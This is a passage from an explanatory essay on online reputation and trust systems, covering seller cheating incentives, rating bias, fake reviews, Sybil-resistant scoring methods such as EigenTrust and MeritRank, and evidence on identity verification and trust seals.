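Slow delivery makes this more tempting. In the first section's calculation, buyers shunned a cheat from the next round onwards. Suppose instead that it takes k rounds for word to get out. The seller now gains 20 units in each of those k rounds, and loses 15 in every round after that. If d is the chance of another round, honesty pays only if

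d^k ≥ 4/7.

At d = 9/10, honesty is more profitable for a seller if buyers discover cheating within five rounds, but cheating is more profitable if they take six. The same score and the same expected future can therefore keep a seller honest when parcels arrive in days but not when they take weeks.

A seller who cheats may also be able to return under a new account. At Eschenbaum and Liebert's estimate of $1,650 a week, starting again would cost an average good seller roughly $21,000 over the three months it takes to rebuild a rating. This is probably too high, because the loss shrinks as the rating recovers. A seller who could gain more than that from unshipped orders could profit by taking the money and opening a new account. *Silk Road 1* names Tony76 as the largest scammer on that market up to mid-2012. Tony76's haul was about a tenth the size of a $2.9 million Bitcoin balance that may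 have belonged to Silk Road. That is roughly $290,000, far more than $21,000, although such a large seller would also have had a more valuable name to lose.

Escrow prevents this kind of scam by keeping the money from the seller, but the operator then holds it. Andrei and colleagues note that sellers fear operators will close the market and steal everything in escrow, and that the police may seize it. Buyers can't take an anonymous operator to court either.

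An operator therefore faces much the same choice as a seller, but with more money at stake, and even a perfect seller score doesn't protect buyers if the operator steals it. Suppose a market charges a 4 percent commission and holds two weeks of sales in escrow at any time. The escrow equals the commission from 50 weeks of trade. If the operator expects the market to last less than about a year, stealing the money pays better than running the market honestly, even before counting the cost of keeping the site online.

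## Can the ratings behind a score be trusted?

The high share of positive ratings on Silk Road could mean that almost every parcel arrived as promised, or that many problems were missing from the ratings. False or missing reports can mislead buyers even if no seller replaces an account.

### Unhappy customers who keep quiet

On a site where buyers and sellers rate each other, a buyer who leaves a bad rating risks getting one in return. In *The Value of Bad Ratings*, Keser and Späth (2020) cite studies by Dellarocas and Wood (2008) and by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), which found that some dissatisfied buyers held back negative ratings when they feared retaliation.

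Fear of retaliation is only one reason ratings skew positive. Nosko and Tadelis found that eBay buyers complained about sales much more often than they left negative ratings, even when sellers could not retaliate directly. Fradkin and colleagues found that 20 percent of Airbnb guests who said privately that they would not recommend a host still gave a favourable public rating. On the Chinese marketplace Taobao, a missing rating automatically counts as positive.

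A seller who often cheats can still have a high score if most cheated buyers leave no rating. Suppose a bookseller ships only 60 percent of orders. Of the buyers who get their book, 70 percent leave a positive rating, but only 10 percent of the cheated buyers leave a negative one. Out of 100 sales, the seller collects 42 positive ratings and 4 negative ones, so the profile shows 91 percent positive. Yet the seller's 60 percent shipment rate is well below the 70 percent chance of shipment that the buyer in the first section needed.

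Nosko and Tadelis proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all their sales, including unrated ones. The cheating bookseller then scores 42 percent, while one who always ships scores 70 percent. This works as long as satisfied buyers are more likely than dissatisfied ones to leave a positive rating.

Silence also weakens the deterrent. In the first section's calculation, cheating gained the seller 20 units and cost 15 in every later round. If a cheated buyer reports the sale with probability f, the expected loss shrinks in proportion, and honesty pays only if

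f ≥ 4(1 − d)/(3d),

where d is again the chance of another round. At d = 9/10, about 15 percent of cheated buyers must speak up. At d = 3/4, it takes 44 percent. The bookseller above, whose victims report one time in ten, does better by cheating in either case.

Ratings can also drift upwards over the years. Filippas, Horton and Golden studied this in an online marketplace and trace it to raters who don't want to harm the person they rate. If most workers have five stars, a four-star rating does real damage, so a considerate employer gives five, which makes four stars look even worse to the next employer.

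### Designs that bring out bad ratings

One remedy for retaliation is to hide both ratings until each side has written one. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels found in laboratory tests that changes of this kind made ratings more accurate and trade more efficient. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz later ran a large experiment on Airbnb, where hiding reviews in this way led people to write more reviews, retaliate less and give lower ratings. But it did not reduce adverse selection on the site, so more candid reviews did not noticeably change who did business there.

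Some sites offer no bad rating, only a "like" or a heart. Keser and Späth tested the effect of limiting ratings this way in the same kind of 20-round trust game that Wibral used. After each round, the buyer could rate the seller, and later buyers saw the totals. Sellers never learned their own ratings, so the ratings could not work simply as praise or blame. In one version, buyers could give a good rating, a bad one or none. In another they could give only a good rating or none, and in a third only a bad rating or none.

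Buyers sent significantly less when they could give only good ratings than when they could give only bad ratings or both kinds, and they also earned less. Allowing only bad ratings instead of both had no significant effect on what buyers sent. Sellers returned a larger share when buyers could give only bad ratings than when buyers could give only good ones, but neither share differed significantly from what sellers returned when buyers could give both.

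One likely reason is that, in the version with only good ratings, a missing rating could mean that the buyer had sent nothing, felt indifferent or lost money. Also, nothing could cancel a seller's good rating.

This seems to conflict with Yamagishi and Matsuda's third experiment, where quality rose over time under positive-only ratings and fell under negative-only ones. But sellers in that experiment could discard an account and its bad ratings, while Keser and Späth's sellers could not. Bad ratings are therefore most useful on platforms where accounts are hard to replace.

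Platforms could also pay people for honest ratings, but they usually have no independent record of what happened. Paying raters for agreeing with each other instead backfires, because it can reward a false rating. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives an example in which half of all sellers are good and half are poor. Buyers have a good experience 85 percent of the time with a good seller and 45 percent of the time with a poor one. After a buyer has a bad experience, the next buyer still has a 54 percent chance of a good one, so the first buyer's best chance of matching the next rating is to report "good".

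The "peer-prediction" method instead treats each report as a forecast of another buyer's report and pays for the forecast's accuracy. A report of "good" counts as a forecast that the other buyer will report "good" with 71 percent probability, and a report of "bad" lowers that probability to 54 percent. If p is the forecast probability, the platform can pay 1 − (1 − p)² when the other buyer reports "good" and 1 − p² when the other buyer reports "bad". An unhappy buyer then expects 0.751 for telling the truth and 0.720 for lying, while a happy buyer expects 0.795 for telling the truth and 0.764 for lying.

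These payments reward honesty only if the other raters are honest. If everybody else always reports "good", reporting "good" pays best even for a buyer who lost money. A seller who controls several rating accounts could report "good" from all of them and collect the payments as well as the praise.

### Bought reviews

Sellers can also recruit strangers to write reviews. Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied private groups on Facebook and other sites where Amazon sellers bought reviews. Typically, a recruit buys the product, posts a five-star review and gets the money back from the seller. The purchase is real, so limiting reviews to customers doesn't prevent these reviews.

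When sellers bought fake reviews, their products' average ratings and number of reviews rose significantly but only for a short time, and the researchers found that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that sellers bought fake reviews mainly for low-quality products, rather than for good new products that needed a few reviews to get started.

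In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans businesses from creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-written reviews attributed to people who don't exist. It also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. Businesses that knowingly break the rule can face civil penalties, which are a much weaker threat to a pseudonymous seller the regulator cannot find than to a company with a known address and assets. The rule therefore protects scores best where sellers could be identified anyway.

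Language models have made fake reviews nearly free to write. Meng and colleagues reported in 2025 that people in their experiments did no better than chance at telling machine-written product reviews from real ones, and neither did language models. A platform therefore has to rely less on how a review reads and more on who posted it, whether that person bought anything, and which other accounts they have rated.

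### How many accounts can one person run?

A seller can open the reviewing accounts himself instead of recruiting reviewers. Douceur (2002) argues in *The Sybil Attack* that the members of a network can't detect this without an authority that verifies identities, except under conditions that no large network meets.

Without such an authority, a member can either test a new account directly or accept the word of accounts that have already passed a test. A direct test must require something that one person could not do for two accounts at once. For example, each account might have to solve a different computational puzzle within a minute. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest member, who may have only a phone. Douceur shows that somebody with 100 times that member's computing power can then pass as 100 people.

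All the tests also have to take place at the same time, or an attacker can solve one puzzle, open an account, and use the same computer for the next one, without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because a member can keep asking an account to produce pieces of a large file. But these tests fill most of each participant's disk, which leaves little space for anything useful.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose the network accepts any account that ten existing accounts vouch for. Ten colluding members, or one attacker with the resources to pass as ten, can then vouch for an unlimited number of fakes. Even an attacker with one weak computer can exploit members who test newcomers at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker can appear under a new name to each group of ten in turn and end up with 100 accepted accounts.

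Many networks avoid these problems by implicitly relying on an authority. Douceur's examples include a storage system that identifies computers partly by their internet addresses, which a central body allocates. Such a system can lose its protection if the rules for allocating addresses change for unrelated reasons.

An attacker who can open 100 accounts may gain little from most of them. In *Manipulating Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2009) studied networks where members earn tokens by serving others and spend them on service. Extra accounts make a member more likely to get work. By their formula, a member who has half as many chances to earn as to spend, and who stops working after saving ten tokens, can pay for about 50 percent of the services they want. One fake account raises this to 91 percent and a second to 99 percent, so a third would add little. A modest charge per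 account may therefore be enough to discourage members from opening many. But as more members open extra accounts, those without them get less work and have more reason to open their own, so Kash and colleagues advise designers to act early.

If a site ranks sellers by their number of good ratings, a good rating from the hundredth fake account raises a seller's total by as much as one from the first. Designers have therefore looked for ways to make ratings from fake accounts count for little.

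### Weighting ratings by the rater's own score

An obvious idea is to give more weight to raters whom others trust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina developed this idea in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off damaged or fake files as real ones. Each user counts the good downloads from every other user, subtracts the bad ones, and replaces any negative result with zero. The user then divides these numbers by their total, so that everyone has one unit of trust to give out and a group of cheats can't give each other arbitrarily high ratings.

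The division loses some information, because a user who has sent only bad files gets a zero, the same as a user nobody has dealt with.

A three-account network from Tang (2008), in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*, can illustrate the calculation. A has had good experiences with B and C, and gives half a unit of trust to each. B gives all its trust to C, and C gives all its trust to A. Every account starts with a score of one third, and in each round it passes its score on in these proportions:

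- After one round, A has 0.33, B has 0.17 and C has 0.50.
- After two rounds, A has 0.50, B has 0.17 and C has 0.33.
- The scores eventually settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C.

A and C have the same score, even though A has one supporter and C has two, because A's supporter has a high score and gives all its support to A. Each account's score also measures how often a person would visit it if they followed these ratings at random for a long time.

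Now suppose B opens a fake account, D. B stops recommending C and gives all its trust to D, which gives all its trust back to B. Someone who wanders through the network and reaches B can never leave the pair, so B and D end up with all the trust in the network.

Kamvar and colleagues deal with such groups by choosing in advance a few accounts that everybody must trust to some extent, such as those of the network's designers. In each round, a fixed share of all trust goes straight to these accounts. The table shows what happens if A is the trusted account and receives 20 percent of all trust this way.

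| Account | No trusted account | A trusted, no attack | A trusted, B adds a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| D (fake) | – | – | 0.26 |

The trusted account keeps B from taking all the trust, but B still rises from last place to first with a single fake account. Real networks are much larger than this example. Kamvar and colleagues report that in simulations EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70 percent of users worked together to subvert it. The protection depends on choosing the trusted accounts well, because one that belongs to the cheats will pass trust to the rest of their group.

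### Why treating all accounts alike fails

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no scoring formula can prevent manipulation through fake accounts without relying on trusted accounts. Their theorem covers every rule that uses only the pattern of ratings, so that renaming the accounts would not change the scores. Unless such a rule gives everyone the same score, there are networks in which somebody can use fake accounts to catch up with a higher-ranked account.

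Tang sketches the proof, which uses a mirror image of the network. Suppose B, the lowest-ranked account in the example, opens two fake accounts, A* and C*, and has them copy the behaviour of A and C. A* recommends B and C*, and C* recommends A*. B now recommends both C and C*. The network then has two identical halves that meet at B, so any formula that uses only the pattern of recommendations must give A* the same score as A. B now controls an account that scores the same as A, which used to outrank B.

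B does even better in basic EigenTrust, where all five accounts get a score of 0.2 and B itself moves from last place to a tie for first. B didn't have to trick any honest user into rating a fake, and could plan the whole attack by reading the public ratings. Loiseau notes that the theorem holds even if attackers may add only one account rather than a copy of the whole network.

The theorem means that the formula behind a public score cannot fully protect it from such attacks. A site also has to make accounts scarce or treat some of them differently from others. But the attacks aren't always profitable. If each account takes real money or effort to create, copying a network of a million users is infeasible.

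### Counting only the trust that reaches the viewer

One way to treat accounts differently is to start from the person asking for a score. Vera is choosing a seller and already trusts Xan and Yan, two people she has dealt with. The numbers below measure how much good service one person has had from another.

| Who trusts | Whom | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Vera | Xan | 5 |
| Vera | Yan | 3 |
| Xan | Hana | 4 |
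| Xan | Kit | 1 |
| Yan | Max | 2 |
| Max | Kit | 2 |

If each row is a pipe with that capacity, a seller's score is the most water that could flow from Vera to that seller, which mathematicians call the maximum flow. Hana gets 4, because Xan's pipe to her is the narrowest on the route. Kit gets 1 through Xan and 2 through Max, for a total of 3. Max gets 2.

Suppose Max, a cheat, opens 1,000 accounts that all praise him. His score stays at 2, because any water that reaches him or his fake accounts has to pass through Yan's pipe, and Max cannot widen that pipe by adding others on his own side. He can raise his score only by giving good service to Yan or to somebody else Vera's trust can reach. Cheng and Friedman's theorem doesn't apply, because the rule treats Vera's account differently from all the others, and a copy of her account would not get the same treatment.

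Max can still overtake Kit by withdrawing his recommendation, which cuts Kit's score from 3 to 1. A rule that ranks sellers by the shortest chain of recommendations from Vera prevents this. Max can break the shortest chain to another seller only if he is on it, and then he is already closer to Vera than that seller. Loiseau lists a path-based rule of this kind as safe against fakes for both scores and ranks, while maximum flow is safe only for scores. But the rule ignores how strong the links in a chain are, so Vera loses useful information. Tang finds the same general conflict between making scores hard to manipulate and making them informative.

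A more serious problem is that Max can pass his trust on. If he recommends each of his fakes with a capacity of 2, each of them also gets a score of 2. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) call this a parallel attack in *MeritRank*. Maximum flow limits each account's score but not the total. If the network shares out rewards according to score, Max can collect 1,001 times. In a market, he could use each fake account to cheat one buyer, and none of the complaints would be against his own account. To prevent that, a site would have to make Yan's or Max's recommendations count for less after one of the fakes cheats.

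MeritRank limits the total. It sends imaginary walkers out from the viewer along the recommendations, and an account's score depends on how many reach it. Walkers who reach Max have to choose among his fakes, so 1,000 fakes side by side attract no more walkers between them than one would. Max could instead arrange his fakes in a chain, where each recommends the next. To limit this, every walker stops at each step with a fixed probability. If that probability is 40 percent, the first fake gets 60 percent of Max's visitors, the second gets 36 percent, and so on. Even an endless chain adds only

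0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1.5

times Max's own score. MeritRank can also reduce the score of any account that nearly all walkers reach through the same intermediary, since fakes usually depend on one real account for their connection to everyone else.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested these rules on 153 weeks of activity in the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a cryptocurrency. The data included 2,057 users, and likes, replies and votes served as ratings. They simulated an attack in which one of the ten highest-scoring users added fakes every week. Stopping the walkers early limited the attacker's gain, and the penalty for depending on one intermediary limited it further and distorted the scores less.

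A third rule, which gave less weight to old ratings, made the attack more profitable. An attacker can always supply fresh ratings from new accounts, while much of an honest user's record is old. The rule is still appealing because people change, and an old record can protect a seller who has turned dishonest.

### Payments as recommendations

Path-based scoring does not need written reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to x402, a payment system that software agents use to buy online services, with a typical payment of one cent. If a buyer has paid provider P, and another customer of P has also paid provider Q, some of the buyer's trust can flow to Q. An attacker who wants to promote Q can create customers for free, but those customers have to spend money at P, which the attacker doesn't own.

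Simpler ranking rules are much cheaper to beat. If a site ranks providers by their number of customers, an attacker can pay himself from many accounts and lose only the transaction fees. Counting only customers who also use another provider, P, barely helps, because each fake account can buy the cheapest thing P sells.

Ramji and colleagues compared these rules using 66 million payments and simulated attacks on the rankings of 813 buyers. Manipulating their preferred version cost attackers 20 percent of what those buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 percent for a rule that counts shared customers. That version also predicted real choices better, putting the provider a buyer tried next at the top of the list 23.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for a ranking by number of customers.

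The average buyer in the data had spent about $37, so at the same rate an attacker could mislead that buyer for about $7.50. That is ample protection for a one-cent purchase but very little for a $500 one. A payment also shows only that somebody chose a provider, not that the service was good. The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses, so it doesn't cover a provider who serves a buyer well for months in order to recommend a fraud.

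### What honest newcomers lose

Suppose Nora is a new seller who has served 50 people well, but none of them has any connection to Vera. Nora's score with Vera is zero, the same as that of a fake account with 50 fake customers. *Anduin* leaves such providers unrated. In *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025), a similar proposal, payments from accounts with no standing add nothing to a seller's reputation, however many there are. This stops sellers from using large numbers of fake accounts to raise their scores, but it also ignores honest customers who are new.

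Nora's prospects improve when one of her customers sells something to Xan. But MeritRank's penalty may then apply to her, because every route from Vera to Nora runs through that one customer. Nasrulin and colleagues set the penalty at one half in some of their tests, which would halve Nora's already small score. A new seller with one real supporter is indistinguishable in the ratings from a fake seller with one real accomplice.

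In *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks*, Nasrulin, Chotkan and Pouwelse (2023) describe a system based on MeritRank that they deployed to 27,259 users. They acknowledge that it may overlook honest work by people with no connection to the viewer, and they try to limit this by having users keep dealing with some unknown and low-rated partners. Somebody then has to take the risk of trying Nora, which is the same public goods problem that Bolton and colleagues found in their laboratory market. Fake accounts also get some of these trial encounters, so the network has to keep each encounter small.

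Established members could introduce newcomers instead. In *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026), a new account's starting score depends on the reputation of its endorsers. In a test on data from the review site Epinions, newcomers with highly rated endorsers started with higher scores than those with poorly rated ones. This helps newcomers who know highly rated members. Nora, who doesn't, might have to buy an endorsement, and the member who sells it to her could sell one to Max as well.

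Combining several signals has a similar drawback. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, proposes ranking authors by the weakest of several scores, so that inflating one score achieves nothing. In simulations, networks of fake accounts and floods of machine-generated papers lost rank once they grew beyond a small size. But honest authors' ranks matched the quality of their work less closely, since one weak score is enough to lower a good author's rank.

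## Do identity checks do better than scores?

An identity check seems to fix many of the weaknesses of scores. Someone with one passport can't easily open 1,000 accounts, a banned cheat can't pose as a newcomer, and a cheated buyer knows whom to sue. But this is hard to test, because most experiments that "reveal identity" change only one of the things a check provides. Some show players a classmate's name, others show guests a stranger's photograph, and very few involve anyone examining a document.

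### Named and unnamed players

Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2017), in *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, had 154 students in Kunming, China, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. About half saw their partner's name. In each round, a player could cooperate, which cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2, or defect, which took 1 unit from the partner. A player could also punish, which cost 1 unit and took 4 from the partner. Each pair played one series of rounds, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one.

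When players were named, cooperation replaced defection as the most common choice. The median player gained 0.40 units per round with names and lost 0.32 without them. Players who defected more often tended to earn more when unnamed and less when named.

Purely selfish players could have cooperated in both conditions. A player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 units instead of 1, then loses 1 unit in each later round if cooperation ends. By the first section's formula, cooperation is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least two thirds, and here it was three quarters. Names were therefore not needed to create an incentive to cooperate, but they may have made players more confident that their partner would cooperate in return. Wang and colleagues only speculate that this happened.

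The names also belonged to classmates, who already knew each other and could expect to meet again. The experiment therefore varied whether participants were dealing with someone they knew, and perhaps whether their choices could have consequences outside the laboratory. Learning a stranger's legal name does not give a buyer that acquaintance or that chance of consequences.

Knowing one's partners doesn't always increase cooperation. In *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation*, Hoenow (2025) ran a one-round public goods game with 144 people in ten Namibian villages. Players in groups of four each put between 0 and 10 coins into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. Players either sat with their group or knew only that their three partners were among the 11 other people in their part of the workshop. In both conditions, nobody saw what anyone else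 contributed.

People who knew who their partners were gave 3.31 coins on average, compared with 4.44 among people who didn't. A gap this large would occur by chance about 6.5 percent of the time if disclosure made no difference. The gap was wider and statistically stronger among the 114 people who had answered both questions about the rules correctly. In the groups that sat together, players gave more if their group included friends or relatives. Those whose partners were all friends or relatives gave about as much as the average player who didn't know who their partners were.

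These results may differ from Wang and colleagues' because contributions in Namibia were secret, so a player who gave nothing risked no damage to their reputation. The students in Kunming knew what each named partner had done to them and could respond. The games and the people also differed in other ways. The earlier experiments that Hoenow reviews had mixed results too. Bohnet and Frey found more cooperation when group members could identify each other, while Brosig and Weimann found no difference.

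In *Effects of co-players' identity and reputation in the public goods game*, Sampaio, Freitas and colleagues (2023) had 759 Brazilians play a public goods game online with programmed partners. Some players saw the partners' first names or faces, some saw a graph of how often the partners had cooperated, and others saw both or neither. Names or faces alone made no significant difference to cooperation. A cooperative record raised the odds that a player would contribute by about 46 percent, and a record of free-riding lowered them by about 26 percent.

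When a name accompanied the record, neither a good nor a bad record had a significant effect. Sampaio and colleagues conclude that names soften the effect of a reputation. However, they compared each group only with players who had no information. The effects with names were smaller but pointed in the same directions, so the difference between records with and without names could be due to chance. The money was also imaginary, and a first name gave players no way to find or punish anyone, so the experiment does not test recourse. It does show that a record is more informative than a bare name. Yamagishi and Matsuda's market suggests the same, since a lasting mark with no name attached worked as well there as ratings.

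### Photographs, names and reviews on Airbnb

People who rent out a spare room care who the other party is, and lodging sites have encouraged users to show their names and faces. *Trust and reputation in the sharing economy* (Ert, Fleischer and Magen, 2016) found that Airbnb hosts whose photos looked more trustworthy charged higher prices, and that people in a controlled experiment were more likely to choose these hosts. Review scores had no effect on prices or the likelihood of a booking, according to ISRAEL21c's *Airbnb host profile pic affects consumer booking*.

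Guests may still pay attention to reviews. If nearly every host has an excellent score, the scores can't explain why one host charges more than another. When Ert and his co-authors varied the scores, people responded to them, although the photo still mattered.

Guests also learn little from a photo about how a host will behave, and the effect of photos may depend on the setting. A 2019 replication by Jaeger and colleagues had mixed results, according to FORRT's *Trust and reputation in the sharing economy*, a record of repeated studies. Ert and Fleischer found in *The evolution of trust in Airbnb* that the price premium for trustworthy-looking hosts may have disappeared after Airbnb removed host photos from the main search screen.

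Photos and names also show which social groups a person belongs to, and people tend to trust those who resemble them. Abrahao, Parigi and colleagues (2017), in *Reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users*, tested whether a good record can overcome this tendency. They recruited 8,906 Airbnb users for a trust game like Wibral's. Each participant saw five profiles, supposedly of other users, and could send them up to 100 credits in total.

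The profiles varied in how closely they matched the participant's age group, gender, marital status and home state. When records were similar, participants sent fewer credits to people who were less like them. But when one of the least similar people had a better record than everyone else, that person received about 15 more credits than the person who matched the participant in every respect. More risk-averse participants, as measured by a lottery question, sent this well-rated stranger 4 to 8 fewer credits than other participants did.

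Abrahao and colleagues found a similar pattern in one million requests to stay with Airbnb hosts. Hosts with better ratings and more reviews attracted guests who differed more from them in age and gender. This fits the experiment, although the booking data alone can't show that the reviews caused it.

Neither analysis covered race, where the evidence of harm is strongest. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky (2017), in *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, sent about 6,400 Airbnb hosts in five American cities booking requests from invented guests who differed only in name. Hosts accepted about 50 percent of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42 percent from guests with distinctively African American names.

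In *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy* (2020), Ruomeng Cui, Jun Li and Dennis Zhang ran similar experiments and added reviews. When guests had no reviews, hosts were 19 percentage points less likely to accept those with African American names. When guests in both groups had one positive review, the difference was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that many hosts had used race as a substitute for information about the individual guest. A single review from a stranger supplied better information, but guests cannot get a first review until a host accepts them.

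A platform can avoid some of this discrimination by checking a name without displaying it. In 2018, Airbnb announced that hosts would see a guest's photo only after accepting the booking. Airbnb still knows who the guest is, so it can ban them or help the police.

### Do buyers pay more to a verified seller?

eBay used to let sellers pay a small fee to have a credit information company confirm their identity. Verified sellers got an icon next to their username. Ordinary sales data can't show what the icon was worth, because the sellers who paid for it usually had a good record already. Economists therefore sold about 120 iPod Shuffles, which cost about $50 in shops, through four accounts. Two accounts had the icon and two did not. In each pair, one account had 18 positive ratings and the other had none.

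The verified accounts attracted more bids, but the winning bids were no higher. Among accounts with good ratings, the icon may have lowered winning bids. Swanson's established postcard account earned a premium of about 8 percent over his new ones, although that estimate was imprecise too.

The icon showed that somebody could trace the seller, which is of little use for a $50 purchase. Many buyers may also not have known what it meant. Because the same people ran all four accounts, the experiment, like Swanson's, could not show whether some sellers behave better than others. The icon also did not fully reassure eBay, which suspended the verified account with good ratings for about a week because a sudden rise in sales from a new computer looked suspicious.

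A badge has to be prominent to influence buyers. According to the American Marketing Association's *When a trust badge changes what sellers do* (2026), fewer than 1 percent of buyers on one platform looked at the detailed ratings on sellers' profile pages. Building more of that information into the badge worked better than displaying it separately. But badges can concentrate sales among large sellers, which makes it harder for small ones to build a record.

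Verification may matter more where there are no scores. Shi and Viswanathan (2023), in *Optional Verification and Signaling in Online Matching Markets*, ran a randomised experiment on a dating site that had no ratings and where most of what users wrote about themselves was unchecked. Users who chose to verify received more messages from desirable partners. They also approached others more often, so the benefits did not come only from other people's greater trust. The most desirable men were more likely than other men to verify, but among women, those of medium desirability were the most likely to. People therefore can't assume that a voluntary badge identifies the most desirable candidates.

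### Why a trust seal attracted untrustworthy sites

A certification badge can even be a sign that a website is less trustworthy. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified and uncertified sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a firm that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each program the site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

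| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal | BBBOnLine privacy seal | No BBBOnLine privacy seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 | 284 | 515,898 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 | 3 | 13,196 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The pattern remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. Sites with BBBOnLine's stricter seal did better than average, but there were too few to rule out chance.

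A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A customer who knew this should have been slightly more suspicious of a site after seeing the seal.

Adverse selection can produce this result because a dishonest site often has more to gain from looking safe. Suppose a seal costs $2,500 a year. A well-known honest shop would gain $3,000 from it, because most customers already trust the shop, while an unknown dishonest shop would gain $20,000. If the certifier approves everyone, both shops buy the seal, and raising the fee to $5,000 drives out only the honest one. Suppose instead that the certifier keeps the fee at $2,500, gives no refunds, and inspects applicants carefully enough to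 reject dishonest shops nine times out of ten. The dishonest shop's expected gain falls to $2,000, which is less than the fee, so it no longer applies.

TRUSTe relied mainly on what sites said about their own practices. The sites also paid its fees, which gave it a reason to approve them. It revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none required a site to change anything.

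Edelman suggests that many customers are slow to stop believing a worthless seal. TRUSTe's earliest members were reputable companies, and their good name may have helped later, less trustworthy members. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 sites certified in January 2006.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of these findings, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, because TRUSTe's rules mostly concerned what sites disclosed about personal data. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and keep the seal. Edelman's choice of test therefore matters, and he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But customers who saw the word "trust" probably expected protection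 from junk mail and spyware.

A fee can also attract the right people. In *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency*, Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) studied an online labour market where freelancers could pay for an "available now" badge. Those who paid were better candidates on average, and employers who could see the badge sought them out. Such a badge benefits workers with time to spare the most, unlike the seal, which was most useful to the dishonest shop.

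An identity check has one advantage over the TRUSTe seal. Cheats who verify with their own documents are easier for victims and the police to find, so the check is riskier for them than for honest sellers. That advantage disappears if cheats can use somebody else's documents or if nobody pursues them.

### Real names and online manners

Two large changes to the rules for online comments give some evidence on how names affect conduct, although neither involved trade. The *Huffington Post*, an American news site, originally let readers open as many accounts as they liked. In December 2013, it began to require commenters to verify their accounts through Facebook, but still let them use pseudonyms. In June 2014, it moved to Facebook's comment system, which showed commenters' real names.

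In *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, Alfred Moore, Rolf Fredheim and colleagues (2021) analysed about 45 million comments from these three periods, using word choice to measure how complex the reasoning was. The comments improved when accounts became harder to replace. They got worse when real names appeared, but remained better than in the first period.

So most of the benefit seems to have come from lasting pseudonyms, as Friedman and Resnick's theory would predict. But each change may also have affected who commented. The move to Facebook's system showed comments to users' friends and relatives, and some people may have stopped writing about sensitive subjects.

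From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities, typically with their national registration numbers, before letting them post. Users could still appear under a nickname, so the law mainly made them traceable. Daegon Cho found in *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (2011) that abusive language decreased somewhat and that people posted less at first but not in the long run. In the government's own figures, malicious comments fell only slightly, from 13.9 to 13.0 percent of the total. South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the law in 2012, partly because it saw no clear reduction in illegal posts and because users had moved to foreign sites.

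Commenters and sellers misbehave for different reasons. A rude comment earns no money, and many people write one in anger, so reminding them that they could be traced may be enough to stop them. A fraudulent seller has planned the crime and can budget for a false identity. Real-name rules could therefore work better on comments than on fraud, though they had only a modest effect even on comments.

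### Where a legal name gives more protection

The best argument for identity checks applies when a score does little to deter the seller from cheating. A court can punish a seller who never intends to trade again, but only if the buyer has enough at stake to sue. Suppose a lawsuit costs a cheated buyer 300 units, and the buyer wins and recovers the price 60 percent of the time. Suing then makes sense only for purchases above 500 units. Above that price, the threat of a lawsuit deters the bookseller described in the first section, who would save 57 percent of the price by not shipping but expect to repay 60 percent.

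A score protects buyers of cheaper goods. If the bookseller has a 90 percent chance of another sale after each round, losing a good record costs 135 units on average. That outweighs the gain from cheating on any order up to about 236 units. For orders between 236 and 500 units, neither the score nor the name deters cheating, so the buyer needs another safeguard, such as escrow.

Identity checks can also make bans last. This matters because deleting a page or account does little to hinder a scammer who has another ready. The Singapore Police Force (2026) reported that information it shared with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, led the company to act against nearly 3.8 million scam-linked pages and accounts in 2026. About 3.6 million of these were dormant "shell pages" (Sun, 2026, *3.6m 'shell pages' on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams*).

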